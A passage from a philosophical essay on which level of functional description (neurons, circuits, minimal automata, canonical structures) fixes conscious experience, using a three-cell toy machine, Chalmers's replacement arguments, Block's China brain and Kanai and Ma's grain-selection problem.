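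An image of both of these smaller machines would have to ignore both a and b, so it would merge all four states into one. Suppose the counting machine and the remembering machine were each sufficient for the same experience. Both would then be critical grains, and their only common image would be a one-state automaton, which a stone implements. A brain would be in this position if it contained two circuits that worked differently but were each sufficient for the same headache.

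The three-cell machine can't have this problem, because its images form a single line from eight states down to one. A finite automaton has a unique coarsest sufficient image if, whenever two of its images are sufficient, the most detailed image they have in common is sufficient too. Organizational invariance does not guarantee that this condition holds.

Comparing creatures makes it seem quite likely that there are several critical grains. If an octopus can feel the same kind of pain as a person, it may do so through an organization that shares no interesting coarse-graining with ours.

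### From neurons to hemispheres

Chalmers says that swapping a neuron for a chip makes no difference to functional organization as long as the chip has the right inputs and outputs. This is true if each neuron counts as one component, but false at the grain of ion channels, since the chip has none. Relative to an automaton that describes the channels, replacing the first neuron with a chip is already a coarse-graining.

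If we merge any two of a neuron's internal states that would always lead it to send the same signals, whatever it received, the rest of the network behaves as before, because other neurons respond only to those signals. The grouping is therefore closed. A chip whose states each behave like some state of the neuron need not reproduce the original automaton, but the network that contains the chip still implements this coarser version of it.

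The question of how exactly the signals must match resembles one about explanations of cognition that Egan (2012) addresses in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*. An adding machine has to be reliable only down to the differences its users can detect. Egan applies the same rule to mechanisms in the brain, so how finely a mechanism should be described depends on which differences the processes that use its output can detect. By that standard, a chip's output need not match any detail to which no neighboring neuron responds.

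The same applies to larger parts. In the three-cell machine, y and z together form a part that receives x and u and sends out y. Since z never affects what this part sends, a chip with y alone can replace it. The whole machine can also be treated as one part, with input u and output x. Four states are enough to match its behavior, so a dial with four positions can replace it. The first replacement removes the surplus cell z, and the second also removes the division into cells.

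The same could happen to a brain. Suppose we start with Robot, using Chalmers's round figure of 10¹¹ neurons, and replace two neighboring chips with one that matches the pair's inputs and outputs but need not keep their states separate. If we keep doing this, clusters merge into columns and columns into hemispheres, until one chip is left after about a hundred billion mergers. Outward behavior stays the same throughout, and no merger is larger than the ones just before and after it. It seems that the fading argument should apply, so that experience cannot vanish at one merger and cannot fade while Joe keeps insisting that it is vivid.

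If the argument applied to the whole series, the last chip would have the person's experience. So would anything else with the same input-output behavior, including an enormous table that listed a response to every possible history of inputs. Chalmers doesn't accept this. He allows that such a table may lack a mind altogether, and says that systems with the same behavioral dispositions can differ mentally. The argument must therefore stop applying somewhere in the series.

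The size limits in Chalmers's papers do not determine the grain at which organization must be preserved. His list of changes that preserve organization includes replacing "sufficiently small parts", but whether a part is small enough depends on the grain already chosen. The dancing qualia argument limits the replaced part to a tenth of the system so that the same person remains throughout. A cortical column is far smaller than that, and engineers could replace a hemisphere in several steps.

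The requirement that the organization determine behavior does not stop the series either. A description with only one part can determine all of a system's behavior if that part has enough states, as the eight-position rotary switch does for the three-cell machine. Mogensen makes a similar point in a footnote, noting that replacing pieces larger than neurons might preserve a system's behavioral capacities, in which case it would also preserve the system's "fine-grained" organization as Chalmers defines it. Mogensen then follows Chalmers in discussing single neurons. The next section discusses whether matching behavior could ever be enough.

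Chalmers imagines a series in which tiny people replace the neurons and gradually take over one another's tasks until one of them does everything. As a safeguard, he has them keep a written record of each component's state at every stage, so the marks on paper still have the brain's organization when only one person is left. But he doesn't require a record of each ion channel's state when a chip replaces a neuron, so the safeguard assumes that neurons are the right components to track.

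The fading argument itself suggests a better place to stop. Joe's predicament is absurd because he still judges that his experience is vivid, and we know he does because his organization is the same as the person's. Merging two chips into one changes the organization, and only the outputs are sure to stay the same. If the merged circuits do some of the judging, the new chip may produce the words without the judgment. Experience and judgment could then fade together, and no rational being would be badly wrong about its experience. Chalmers sees nothing odd in experience fading as we fall asleep, because our cognition changes along with it. He also says that in a system with no experience at all there is, in a sense, nobody to be mistaken.

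The replacement argument therefore supports some coarse-graining, until merging starts to affect the subject's judgments about experience. If a circuit does no judging, the size of the replaced circuit seems not to matter. Suppose one chip replaces an entire early visual area and sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the area would have sent. The person, with his mind intact, still judges that the apple looks red. By the reasoning about Joe, it does look red to him, however little of the area's inner organization the chip retains.

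Some neuroscientists would take that result as a reason to reject the argument. Victor Lamme holds that local feedback activity in visual areas is enough for visual experience, even without any brain-wide pattern. If so, removing that activity could remove the experience while leaving the judgments unchanged. As Mogensen points out, a theory like Lamme's already casts doubt on whether healthy people can accurately judge their experience, since local activity need not be available for them to report. Lamme's view is therefore hard to combine with the chip, and someone who finds his evidence convincing should reject step 6.

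We still need to know how much organization a judgment requires in the circuits that produce it. This may be easier to answer than the same question about experience, because Chalmers and many others define psychological states by their causal roles. But the thought experiment starts with neurons, so it assumes without argument that what happens inside a neuron affects a judgment only through the signals the neuron sends. That is a reasonable guess about brains.

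Ma and Kanai propose a different kind of stopping point. They call for an independent criterion of grain, based on the system's own responses to interventions. A table of responses would fail their test because its entries do not constrain one another as the parts of a brain do. Such a criterion would end the series of mergers at a definite point, without relying on anyone's judgments about experience. They acknowledge, however, that different criteria of this kind can select different grains in the same system.

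## How coarse a description can be and still fix experience

Merging states cannot preserve experience without limit, because merging everything leaves the one-state automaton, which every physical system implements, as Chalmers points out. Suppose that merging always preserved experience, and that Ann is looking at a tomato while Bob is looking at a clear sky:

1. Ann sees red because her brain implements M and is in a certain state.
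2. The one-state automaton is a coarser image of M, so any system that implements it has Ann's experience.
3. Bob's brain implements the one-state automaton, so Bob sees red too, and so does a stone.
4. By the same reasoning, Ann has Bob's experience of blue.
5. Ann's brain still implements the one-state automaton when she falls into a dreamless sleep, so she sees red and blue then as well.

If step 5 were true, everything would have every experience all the time. Even philosophers who think everything has a little experience should reject step 5, because it leaves no difference between Ann's experience when she is awake and when she is asleep.

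### The coarsest automaton that still fixes behavior

A natural place to stop merging states is just before the automaton would start to give wrong outputs. We then keep the inputs and outputs distinct, and merge two states only if the automaton would give the same outputs from both, whatever inputs followed.

To find the result, we first group the states by their present output. Then we split any group in which the same input would take two members to different groups, and repeat this until nothing splits. For the three-cell machine (x′ = y, y′ = x XOR u, z′ = z XOR x, with x as the output), we begin with one group for x = 0 and one for x = 1. The next x is the present y, so each group splits in two according to y. The four resulting groups don't split again, because x, y and the input determine the next x and y. States that differ only in z stay together, so z drops out.

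Behavior at this limit includes the responses a system would give to inputs it never receives, so the description can still distinguish states that look the same from outside. A dreaming person and a person in dreamless sleep may both lie still, but they would give different reports if woken, so they count as being in different states.

In his 1996 reply to Putnam, Chalmers proposed a principle of this kind, labeled (++). Suppose that a cognitive system implements two automata, F and G, each sufficient to produce its behavior, and that G implements F. According to (++), the system's cognitive properties then arise from its implementing F, because "the added structure of G is just irrelevant implementational detail". The principle is attractive because a brain implements automata that track its blood flow and temperature in great detail, and few people think that its mind depends on all of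 that detail.

But (++) has a consequence that most functionalists want to avoid:

1. Take two systems that would behave alike under every sequence of inputs, and whose cognitive properties arise from the finite automata they implement.
2. By the minimization theorem of automata theory, any two finite automata with the same input-output behavior have the same minimal automaton as an image.
3. So both systems implement that minimal automaton, and it is sufficient to produce their behavior.
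4. By (++), the cognitive properties of both systems arise from the minimal automaton.
5. So the two systems have the same cognitive properties.

Behavior alone would then determine what goes on in a mind, which is the behaviorism that functionalism was supposed to replace. Chalmers makes this argument about cognitive properties, but it works the same way for experience. It would apply, for example, to a giant lookup table that behaved like a person.

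Cell z shows both the appeal of (++) and the trouble with it. The full machine and its x–y image each produce the machine's behavior, and the full machine implements the image. By (++), any cognitive properties the machine had would arise from x and y alone. That seems right when z is a single bit that nothing reads. But if we replaced z with a complete artificial brain that receives x and sends nothing back, the output would not change, so by (++) any cognitive properties the device had would still arise from x and y alone.

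A defender of (++) can answer that we should apply the principle to the artificial brain as a system in its own right, with outputs at the edge of its circuit. Chalmers makes a similar move for people who are paralyzed, blind and deaf. He counts signals in the optic nerve or visual cortex as their inputs, which he says "simply moves the boundary inward", and he treats outputs the same way.

But what counts as surplus depends on where we draw the boundary. If we attach a lamp that lights up whenever z is 1, z becomes part of the output and the minimal automaton grows from four states to eight. The cells still work exactly as before, so it is hard to believe that the lamp adds anything to what the system experiences.

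### Why combinatorial-state automata are not enough

Chalmers concludes that a functionalist who isn't a behaviorist has to reject either (++) or the idea that finite automata with unstructured states are the basis of cognition. He prefers to replace those automata with combinatorial-state automata (CSAs).

That change alone does not block the argument. A CSA can have just one component, so every minimal automaton is also a CSA. Its single component has one value for each state, and the whole system can serve as that component's region. For the three-cell machine, this one-component CSA is the dial with four positions. If (++) holds for CSAs, cognitive properties arise from the one-component CSA, and behaviorism follows as before.

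A functionalist who takes this way out must therefore also restrict how components are merged. The simplest rule would allow merging the values of a single component but never combining two components. We could still remove z by merging its two values into one, but we could not then replace x and y with a dial.

This rule prevents the collapse. The section on coarser images describes two devices, one that stores x and y and one that stores x and p, where p = x XOR y. They give the same outputs for all inputs, and both reduce to the same four-state automaton. Under the rule, though, neither device's CSA can be simplified further without losing the behavior. Since the two CSAs have different components with different rules, (++) no longer implies that the devices are mentally alike.

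But the rule is too strict for most functionalists. If we start with a component for each molecule in a brain, we can reach a description in terms of neurons only by combining components. Someone who accepts that a silicon chip can replace a neuron has to allow that step but forbid the step from neurons to a single enormous dial. The definition of a CSA doesn't distinguish between the two steps.

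Rejecting (++) also means that a system's experience can depend on a finer automaton even though a coarser one would produce the same behavior. We would then need some other reason to think that blood flow, or cell z, makes no difference.

A weaker version of (++) seems more plausible. Extra structure is irrelevant if removing it leaves the remaining parts affecting one another just as before. Removing z meets this condition because x and y never depended on it, but replacing x and y with a dial does not, because it removes the parts themselves. The weaker principle still doesn't identify a system's parts, so we can apply it only after deciding what they are.

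### Chauvinism and liberalism

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block calls a theory liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that have them. Too coarse a description leads to liberalism, and too fine a description can lead to chauvinism.

One of his examples of liberalism starts from a crude theory of pain. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. If pain were just whatever state plays this role, we could build it from some artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states. This machine would fit the theory but feel nothing.

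One response is to add detail from scientific human psychology. Block replies by imagining Martians who trade with us, read our novels and enjoy our films. Psychologists on both planets then discover that humans and Martians differ as if their designers had made opposite choices wherever they could. For instance, Martians might be born with some capacities that we learn, and might use a lot of memory where we use computation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that Martians don't think or enjoy anything.

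Block considers basing functionalism on a universal psychology that covers every creature with a mind. We would first have to decide which creatures to include, and Block thinks we have no way of knowing whether such a psychology is possible. The search for the right level of detail faces the same difficulty. Comparing conscious and unconscious creatures would help us find that level, but we need some idea of it to sort unfamiliar creatures into the two groups.

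In the dispute about simplified brains, the Martian case is more of a problem for those who claim that a system without the brain's neuronal details cannot be conscious. That claim makes the details necessary for consciousness, so it risks chauvinism. Someone who says only that a faithful copy of the brain's neurons would be conscious isn't being chauvinist, because a detailed automaton can be sufficient for an experience without being necessary for it. Block notes that matching human psychology might likewise be sufficient for some aspects of a mind without being necessary for any.

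Inputs and outputs raise the same problem. If a theory requires inputs and outputs without saying what they are, almost anything might qualify. Block imagines a wealthy sheik who takes control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates it until its credits, debits and growth rates have the same functional organization as his own mind. The sheik may use any economic quantity he likes, including the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block takes it as given that the economy would still have no mental states.

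A more specific description of inputs and outputs excludes too much. If it refers to movements of arms and legs, it excludes snakelike creatures, and if it refers to neural signals, it excludes anything without neurons. Even one person's outputs can change. Block describes someone so badly burned that they communicate best by thinking exciting and dull thoughts, which listeners read from the brain's electrical activity as the dots and dashes of Morse code. Block doubts that any description of inputs and outputs is both specific enough to avoid liberalism and general enough to avoid chauvinism.

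Block's Bolivian example is a weaker objection to CSAs than to the automata he had in mind. A balance of payments and its own fifth derivative are not separate parts of an economy, so Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would rule out many of the sheik's manipulations. An economy that met the requirement would need billions of distinct parts that influenced one another as neurons do. It is much less obvious that such an economy would lack a mind, although many people would share Block's intuition that it would.

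### Levels of description

Chandaria and colleagues locate the right grain by asking which level of description each theory of consciousness treats as critical. They start from three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982: what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Sorting a list of names, for example, is a task that different algorithms can perform, and each algorithm can run on different machines. Chandaria and colleagues divide Marr's implementation level into three, which gives five levels, listed here from coarse to fine:

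| Level | What the description keeps | A view that places consciousness there |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | inputs and outputs | behaviorism |
| Computational | the algorithm that turns inputs into outputs | computational functionalism |
| Intrinsic causal structure | how the physical parts act on one another | integrated information theory |
| Organismic | the functions of a living body | theories that tie experience to bodily regulation |
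| Organism–environment | the body's exchanges with its surroundings | enactivism |

Computational functionalists think that experience depends on the algorithm a system runs. If sorting a list could give rise to experience, then on their view two systems that sorted it by different methods might differ in experience, but two that used the same method on different hardware would not.

Requiring the same algorithm allows more merging than requiring a molecular copy and less than behaviorism does, which is what a functionalist wants. But according to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, it remains an open question what makes two physical processes carry out the same algorithm. The survey also distinguishes two views called computational functionalism. On the view it associates with Turing, computing the right functions is enough for a mind, while on the other, the algorithm used to compute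 them matters too.

The second view is hard to apply to the device that stores x and y and the device that stores p and x. They compute the same outputs, each with two cells and a couple of simple rules, and each can be described in the other's terms. We could say they run one algorithm in two notations or two different algorithms. A computational functionalist needs to know which is right before deciding whether the devices would share an experience.

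A level of this kind need not have its own dynamics either, so it need not be an automaton that the system implements. Chandaria and colleagues define levels by maps that take each finer state to one coarser state. The rule that keeps only x from the three-cell machine is such a map, although x alone is not a coarser image of the machine.

The number of levels depends on theories of consciousness rather than on brains. Chandaria and colleagues include a level if some serious theory locates consciousness there and the features it appeals to cannot be described at the next coarser level. They say they would add a level if a new theory required one. When a theory places requirements on several levels, they treat the finest of these as critical. So if a theory required both a certain algorithm and a certain ion gradient, its critical level would be the one that describes the gradient.

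They also show how much depends on the choice of level. Their statistical model combines confidence in each level with evidence about a particular system. In it, the probability that current language models can be conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. This range reflects different assumptions about which level is critical as much as different readings of the evidence, and they present it as a sensitivity test, not an estimate.

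### Merging states that have the same future

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, base a theory on the merging procedure that produces the minimal automaton. They hold that a functional state consists of everything a system would do from then on under every possible sequence of inputs, so two internal states with the same possible futures are the same functional state. Merging all such states, and ignoring any that the system can never reach, gives what they call the system's canonical functional structure. They propose that if functionalism is true, consciousness depends on properties of this structure.

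They also prove that two deterministic systems with the same complete input-output behavior have the same canonical structure:

1. Let B be the behavior, a function that assigns an output to every finite sequence of inputs.
2. For each sequence u, define the residual behavior Bᵤ, which assigns to any further sequence v the output that B assigns to u followed by v.
3. The residual behaviors form an automaton. Its starting state is B itself, input i takes Bᵤ to the residual behavior for u followed by i, and the output in state Bᵤ is B(u).
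4. Take any system that has behavior B, and send the state it reaches after u to Bᵤ. If two sequences lead to the same state, the system has the same future after both, so the map is well defined.
5. The map sends two states to the same residual behavior exactly when no future inputs could tell them apart. So the merged system is the automaton from step 3 under another name.
6. That automaton depends only on B, so every system with behavior B has the same canonical structure.

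Kanai and Ma say their view is not behaviorism, because it takes into account all possible responses, not just the ones a system happens to make. But this only distinguishes it from a very crude behaviorism. As Block describes behaviorism, having a desire consists in a set of conditionals being true of a system, each of the form "it will emit this output given this input". By the theorem, the canonical structure contains no information beyond such conditionals. If experience depends only on that structure, any two systems with the same dispositions to behave have the same experience, which is the conclusion Chalmers wanted to avoid.

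Kanai and Ma argue only that a functionalist who thinks two systems with the same canonical structure could differ in experience has to name the additional feature that makes the difference. They don't claim that canonical structure does determine experience.

Their example shows how much depends on what counts as an output. A machine has four states, a, b, c and d, and displays "even" in a and b and "odd" in c and d. Input 1 switches it between a and c, or between b and d. Input 0 switches it between a and b, or between c and d. The machine therefore tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s, and does the same for 0s, but it displays only the result for the 1s. Merging a with b and c with d leaves a two-state machine that tracks only whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

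The two counts work in the same way. If we rewired the display to show the count of 0s, the canonical structure would keep that count and drop the other, even though the counting itself hadn't changed. Kanai and Ma accept that different choices of inputs, outputs and time steps can yield different canonical structures, and say that a theory of consciousness must specify which interactions are relevant. The right grain then depends on which interface between a system and its surroundings matters.

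### Counting the inner workings

In their June 2026 paper on simulated consciousness, Kanai and Ma treat the canonical structure as a special case that leaves out too much. They add internal interventions to the interface, such as setting a particular component to 1, and internal readouts, such as the value of one component or the joint value of several. Two states now merge only if every admissible readout would develop in the same way from both, under every admissible intervention and every sequence of inputs. Kanai and Ma call the result the mechanism-enriched canonical structure. It reduces to the original canonical structure when the external output is the only readout and ordinary inputs are the only interventions.

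Two devices can have the same canonical structure but different mechanism-enriched structures. For example, in a device with one register for x and one for y, we can set x to 1 without changing y. A dial with four positions produces the same outputs, but no single part of it holds x. To imitate the change, we would have to turn the pointer by an amount that depended on its current position. A looping circuit differs in the same way from a lookup table or a loop-free circuit that copies its behavior.

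The enriched structure thus avoids collapsing into behaviorism, but it may include too much detail. If reading the z register is an admissible readout, two states that differ only in z no longer merge, so the structure includes z again. If measuring individual molecules were admissible, the structure would include molecular detail. Only a near-duplicate of a brain would then match it, and a theory that required such a match for consciousness would be as chauvinist as any Block criticized.

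The answer therefore depends on which interventions and readouts are admissible, which Kanai and Ma leave to the system's own physical organization. They exclude machinery that is disconnected or merely appended and plays no part in producing the system's current state. It isn't clear whether this excludes z. The circuit reads and rewrites z at every step, but x and y would change in exactly the same way without it.

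*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories, raises a more general objection. It grants that a system's causal organization doesn't depend on an observer. But two systems can share a causal organization and differ in what they are made of, so describing both by that organization is still an abstraction. On this view, Kanai and Ma have moved the abstraction from the labels people give to physical states to the causal structure among those states.

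That is true, but any functionalist intends it, so it is an objection only if the material itself contributes to experience. Kanai and Ma reply that if neurons or metabolism do something that consciousness needs, the target structure should include it, and a simulation without it would fail. This reply covers whatever a material does, but not the possibility that a material matters apart from anything it does. A functionalist denies that possibility, and a critic would have to argue for it.

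### The grain-selection problem

Even with internal interventions included, a system can have more than one suitable grain. The three-cell machine has at least two, the full machine and the x–y image without z. Kanai and Ma leave open which grain is relevant to consciousness, a question they call the grain-selection problem.

Ma and Kanai give a partial answer by setting a minimum on the organization that could matter. The organization must have several variables that constrain one another, so that changing one alters the future of the others. Their example of a system that fails is a bimetallic strip, the thermostat part that bends as it warms. It responds reliably to interventions but has only one variable at the simple grain they consider. The same condition excludes the one-state automaton, the parity image and the four-position dial.

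In the three-cell machine, requiring mutual constraint gives the answer that seemed most plausible earlier. Cells x and y constrain each other. Cell z depends on x, but nothing depends on z, so we can leave it out. A brain is harder because its neurons constrain one another, and so do its columns, larger regions and hemispheres. Even a description with only one variable per hemisphere would meet the condition. Mutual constraint therefore rules out some descriptions that are much too coarse, but leaves most of the range between neurons and hemispheres undecided.

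To choose within that range, Ma and Kanai look for a criterion that depends on the system's own dynamics. They divide the description of a system into three tiers. In the first, an observer gives states arbitrary names. In the second, a scientist chooses a boundary, a set of variables and a set of possible interventions, and experiments can show that this choice was bad. Once the choice is made, a rule in the third tier determines the grain from how the system responds to interventions. One such rule is the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory, which selects the grain with the most integrated information.

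Another rule treats the best grain as the one with the most effective information, a measure developed by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Effective information is the number of bits a system's present state gives about its next state when the system is set to each of its states equally often. With its input held fixed, each of the three-cell machine's eight states leads to a different next state, so the machine has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of effective information. The x–y image has 2 bits, the parity image has 1, and the one-state automaton has none.

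This rule therefore selects the full machine, including z, while the rules based on behavior or mutual constraint leave z out. In a deterministic machine where no two states lead to the same next state, merging states always lowers the effective information, so the rule selects the finest description. Noise, or many states that lead to the same next state, can give a coarser description more effective information. All these rules are objective in the sense that two observers who agreed on a rule, the variables and the interventions would get the same answer. But that doesn't help us choose between the rules, and none of them comes with evidence that experience depends on the grain it selects.

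Kanai and Ma say that their main result does not depend on solving this problem. They prove that if a conscious property depends on a system's intrinsic structure at some grain, then any system with the same structure at that grain has the same property. The result therefore applies to a copy that matches a brain at every grain anyone considers relevant. The spike-only machine matches the brain at only some grains, if any, so we cannot apply the result to it until we know which grain matters.

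## Cases where a finer system seems to lose or change experience

If an automaton is sufficient for an experience, every system that implements a refinement of it has that experience too. An apparent counterexample would keep all the organization of a conscious brain and add more, yet seem to feel nothing or something else. Philosophers and neuroscientists have described several candidates, usually while arguing about other questions. Some implement much less of the brain's organization than people assume, so we have to check which automaton each one refines.

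### A head full of people

Block imagines a body that looks human from the outside but has a hollow head. Inside the head, lights show what the sensory neurons are doing, buttons drive the motor neurons, and a card on the wall shows the system's current state. A crowd of little men works there, each carrying out the instruction in one square of a table that describes how you function. One man, for example, waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. In a larger version, a billion citizens of China do this work by radio for an hour, while satellites display the system's current state. Block thinks we have at least a prima facie reason to doubt that either system has any experience.

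People often retell Block's story with one person for each neuron, but that version implements a different automaton from his original, which has one man for each row of the machine table. The three-cell machine's table has sixteen rows, so Block's method takes sixteen men and a card with eight possible symbols. Only the card carries over from one step to the next, so this arrangement, like the rotary switch, implements the plain eight-state automaton but not the CSA. If three people instead each held up a 0 or a 1 and followed the rule for one cell, they would implement the CSA.

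For a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, each with just two states, the table would need a number of men more than thirty billion digits long, while assigning one person to each neuron would take a hundred billion people. Paul and Patricia Churchland raised a similar objection to Block. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they argued that an adequate description of a mind would require at least as many homunculi as a 1 followed by thirty million zeros. Our intuitions about a crowd that large are not dependable.

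Only the version with one person per neuron tests the refinement claim. Each citizen has memories, moods and plans that no neuron has. If we ignore these and keep only the signals the citizens send, we get the neuron-level automaton M. As long as everyone follows instructions, the nation implements a refinement of M. If M is sufficient for your present experience, the nation has that experience too.

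Putnam had already tried to exclude cases like this. *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) proposes that an organism can feel pain if it has a certain kind of functional organization, as long as it does not divide into parts that each have that kind of organization. Putnam added this condition to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain. The condition contradicts the refinement claim, because the nation of China would have the right organization and would fail to feel pain only because its parts have that kind of organization too.

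Block calls the condition ad hoc and has trouble stating it. If it applies only when all the parts have minds, it does not exclude the hollow head, which also contains lights and buttons. If it applies whenever any part has a mind, it implies that a pregnant woman cannot feel pain. Block therefore tries a version that forbids parts that have the relevant organization and also play a crucial role in giving the whole its organization.

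Block then gives a counterexample to that version. In a distant region of the universe, matter is infinitely divisible and some intelligent creatures are smaller than our electrons. They build tiny ships and fly them to imitate our elementary particles, producing matter that behaves just like carbon and oxygen. You settle there, and after a few years of eating and breathing, you consist mainly of these ships. He thinks you would feel pain just as before, since your synapses would work the same way.

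Human brains also pose a problem for Putnam's condition. Some people remain conscious after surgeons remove or disconnect one hemisphere, so each half of a normal brain may have enough organization to feel pain without the other. If so, the condition seems to imply that a person with two healthy hemispheres feels no pain.

The tiny ships are good evidence that Block doubts the hollow head has experience because of how much organization it lacks. The traveler's body is a refinement of an ordinary human body, with an astronomical number of extra minds in it, and Block judges that the traveler's experience survives. He explains the contrast by noting that the ships change a person's microphysics but leave the psychology and neurophysiology alone. The little men in the hollow head share only a table with you, and the theories that describe your neurons do not describe them. A functionalist can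 agree with Block that the table is too coarse and still hold that adding detail preserves experience.

The nation with one person per neuron lies between these cases, since it keeps the organization of the neurons but not their chemistry. Many people find it absurd that such a nation could have an experience of its own. Chalmers replies that it seems just as unlikely that 10¹¹ neurons could produce consciousness, yet they do. Block had already considered this reply. He admits that a lump of gray tissue seems no more likely to have experience than a crowd of little men, but argues that we know brains have experience because we have brains. He adds that we do not need pain to explain the hollow head's screams, since someone designed the head to imitate ours.

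Block is right that these points leave us without evidence that the nation feels anything, but they are not evidence that it feels nothing. The intuition that a conscious nation is absurd is not evidence either if the same intuition misleads us about neurons. Someone who accepts the fading qualia argument has a reason to think that the nation is conscious, because a citizen with a radio can replace a neuron just as a chip can, provided that the citizen sends the same signals at the right time.

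Timing is the more serious difference. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Block's example could be read as showing that no engineered system is conscious, or merely that the spacing and timing of a computation matter. The citizens would carry out the computation extremely slowly, and an automaton does not specify how long a step takes. Block dismisses the idea that speed matters, imagining a race of intelligent beings who seem inert until we watch them in time-lapse films. Someone who thinks speed matters has to say that no automaton is sufficient for experience unless we add a clock rate. This requirement would weaken functionalism about automata in general, and it would apply equally to a slow system with no extra detail.

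### A machine that remembers every input

Chalmers's result about dials and records of past inputs applies to a machine that keeps a list of all the inputs it has received and chooses its output by looking up that list. A version of his proof takes five steps.

1. Let N be any automaton with the same input-output behavior as the recorder, and suppose that N can reach all of its states from its starting state.
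2. Map each list of inputs to the state that N would be in after receiving those inputs.
3. When another input arrives, the recorder adds it to the list. The longer list maps to the state that N enters from its previous state on that input, so the map preserves transitions.
4. The outputs match because the two machines have the same behavior.
5. Every state of N corresponds to at least one list, so the recorder is a refinement of N.

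Suppose N is the three-cell machine, starting from 1, 0, 0. The list "1, 1, 0" maps to 1, 0, 1, the state the machine reached in our earlier run. The empty list and the list "0, 0, 0, 0" both map to the starting state, because four 0s return the machine to it. These two histories leave the recorder in different states but the three-cell machine in the same state. If N has states that it cannot reach from the start, a dial with a few spare settings can stand in for them.

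A giant lookup table is a recorder of this kind. It is a tree with an output for every possible sequence of inputs, and its present state is a position in the tree. With one binary input per step, it needs about 10⁹⁰ entries to cover 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A finite tree can follow N's table only for a limited time. Chalmers is unsure whether this disqualifies it, since a person with a finite lifetime may have the same limit.

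Suppose the unstructured version of M, which treats each overall state of the brain as a bare label, were sufficient for an experience. A lookup table with the brain's behavior would refine that automaton, or at least the part of it the brain can reach, so the table would have the experience too. Most functionalists find this unacceptable.

The problem lies in assuming that bare labels are enough for consciousness, not in the refinement claim, since the lookup table keeps every distinction that the unstructured automaton makes. The same problem arises with the rotary switch, which has as many positions as the three-cell machine has states and adds no detail. Anyone who thinks the unstructured automaton is sufficient has to credit the switch with whatever experience the three cells have. This conclusion seems worse for the lookup table only because the table is so large.

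Requiring a separate physical region for each component rules out the ordinary recorder. Giving each of the three cells its own recorder, so that three copies of the input list represent x, y and z, does not work either, because the cells have to depend on one another. The rule x′ = y means that changing the second region from a state that stands for 0 to one that stands for 1 should also change the next state of the first region. The first recorder is not affected by the second, so its next state would be the same either way. The same problem arises for any CSA whose components interact.

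Chalmers's exponentially growing system is a more elaborate recorder that does meet the requirement. Each region keeps a string of symbols, and at every step it copies the strings of all three regions, followed by the input. For the three-cell machine, if the regions begin with the strings 1, 0 and 0 and the input is 1, each region holds 1001 after one step. In the first region this string stands for x = 0, because the old y was 0. In the second, the same string stands for y = 0, because the old x and the input were both 1. In the third, it stands for z = 1, because the old z was 0 and the old x was 1. If we swap the second region's string for one that stands for y = 1, the first region copies it on the next step and enters a state that stands for x = 1, as it should.

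In this example the strings grow from one symbol to 4, then 13, then 40, and by a factor of at least 3¹⁰⁰ over a hundred steps. A system with as many components as a brain would reach the edge of the known universe within the equivalent of a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

Chalmers would prefer a definition of implementation that excluded this recorder, but he also describes two ways of accepting it. The first is to grant that a system this enormous has enough going on in it to contain any computation, much as Borges's imaginary library contains every possible book. The second is to treat the link between organization and experience as a law of nature. Such a law need not cover systems that nature does not permit, and Chalmers defends organizational invariance as a claim about the actual world. The second response is enough to defend the refinement claim, and would fail only if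 someone found a fake implementation of reasonable size.

### Unrolling a loop

A system with feedback can also be unrolled into a one-way circuit, as Kanai and Ma show with the x and y cells. Their looped version has one register for each cell and rewrites both registers at every step. The unrolled version has a new pair of nodes for each moment up to some limit (x₀ and y₀, x₁ and y₁, and so on). Gates compute each pair from the previous pair and the current input, and nothing overwrites a node. Starting from (1, 0) with inputs 1, 1, 0, the circuit produces the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the same values x and y took in our earlier run.

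Until it reaches its last node, the unrolled circuit is a refinement of the plain four-state automaton, because its latest pair of nodes behaves as that automaton requires. Its older nodes also keep values that the loop overwrites. Whether the circuit implements the two-component CSA is less clear. We could treat the row of x nodes and the row of y nodes as the two regions, and read each cell's value from the node filled last. On Chalmers's definition, though, we should be able to combine any state of one row with any state of the other. If the x row had reached step 1 and the y row had reached step 3, the gates would not produce the right next values, because they combine only values from the same step.

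We could avoid such mismatches by treating the step number as a background condition that both rows share. The value of x would then move from place to place, as data do in a computer with virtual memory. Whether unrolling preserves the CSA therefore depends on how we relax the requirement of separate regions.

Kanai and Ma have a stricter standard. Clamping a single register holds y at 1 in the looped machine, but the unrolled circuit needs a separate intervention on every y node. Because no single part of the unrolled circuit plays the role of y throughout, the two machines have different mechanism-enriched structures. Kanai and Ma say that if consciousness requires a persistent part, the unrolled circuit lacks something that the loop has, but they do not claim that consciousness requires one.

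This question matters for Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, which identifies visual consciousness with local feedback. Chandaria and colleagues take the theory to imply that a purely feedforward network would be unconscious however intelligent it became, and they also classify the theory as a form of computational functionalism. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) mentions that others accept this classification on the condition that recurrence is a feature of the algorithm and not of the physical wiring. But the unrolled circuit computes the same values as the loop in the same order, so it seems to run the same algorithm. Defenders of the theory therefore seem to have to give up either its functionalism or its verdict that the unrolled circuit is unconscious.

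Unrolling is best known as a weapon against theories of this kind. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, direct it at any theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure, including recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that ultimately rest on people's reports.
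2. For any recurrent network there are feedforward networks with the same input-output function, and the other way round.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We cannot treat internal workings as a sign of consciousness from the start, because their relation to consciousness is what we want to discover.
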